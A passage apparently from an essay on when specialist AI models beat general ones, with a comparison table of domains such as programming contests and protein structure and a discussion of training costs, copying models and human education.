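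| Early or late specialising | Varies by field | Years of practice or study | Slow | A few, then one | Students, families, the public | Unclear; later choice improved fit |
| AI services | Language and general knowledge | Huge amounts of text | Mixed | Very many | A few AI companies | General training, divided work |
| Programming contests | Algorithms and reasoning | Past problems, many attempts | Fast and exact | One, close to other coding | AI companies | General models with much coding practice |
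| Chemistry problems | Shared by related tasks | Some reactions, much text | Exact for some tasks | Hundreds of tasks | The maker of the base model | General model with chemistry training |
| Protein structure | Little in common with text | 170,000 structures, many sequences | Exact | One | AI companies | Specialist |

Specialists did best where there was one domain, plenty of data or practice, and little to borrow from elsewhere. Exact feedback alone does not explain their success, since programming contests provide it too. Unlike chess, programming contests set a new task in ordinary language each time, so a model can use more of what it learned elsewhere.

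### Copies, people and evolution

Each chemical engineer has to be trained separately, so a country that wants 1,000 of them has to pay for about 4,000 years of study. A company can specialise a model once and run 1,000 copies. In the formula, *s* therefore counts once per domain for the company but once per worker for the country. The country also pays for every child's general schooling.

Few people practise more than two or three professions, so with figures like those above, a general education would never save one person as much as it takes to provide. But nobody can produce a child who already knows chemical engineering, so families have no *S* to compare with a general education. A general education also leaves more professions open to a child whose future work nobody can predict.

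Natural selection couldn't make the comparison either. It could not favor spending *G* in advance on professions that did not exist, so the human capacity to learn had to be useful for problems our ancestors already faced. An engineer, however, can estimate *n*, *s* and *S* beforehand, use a general model that somebody else has already built, or build and test a small version of each system.
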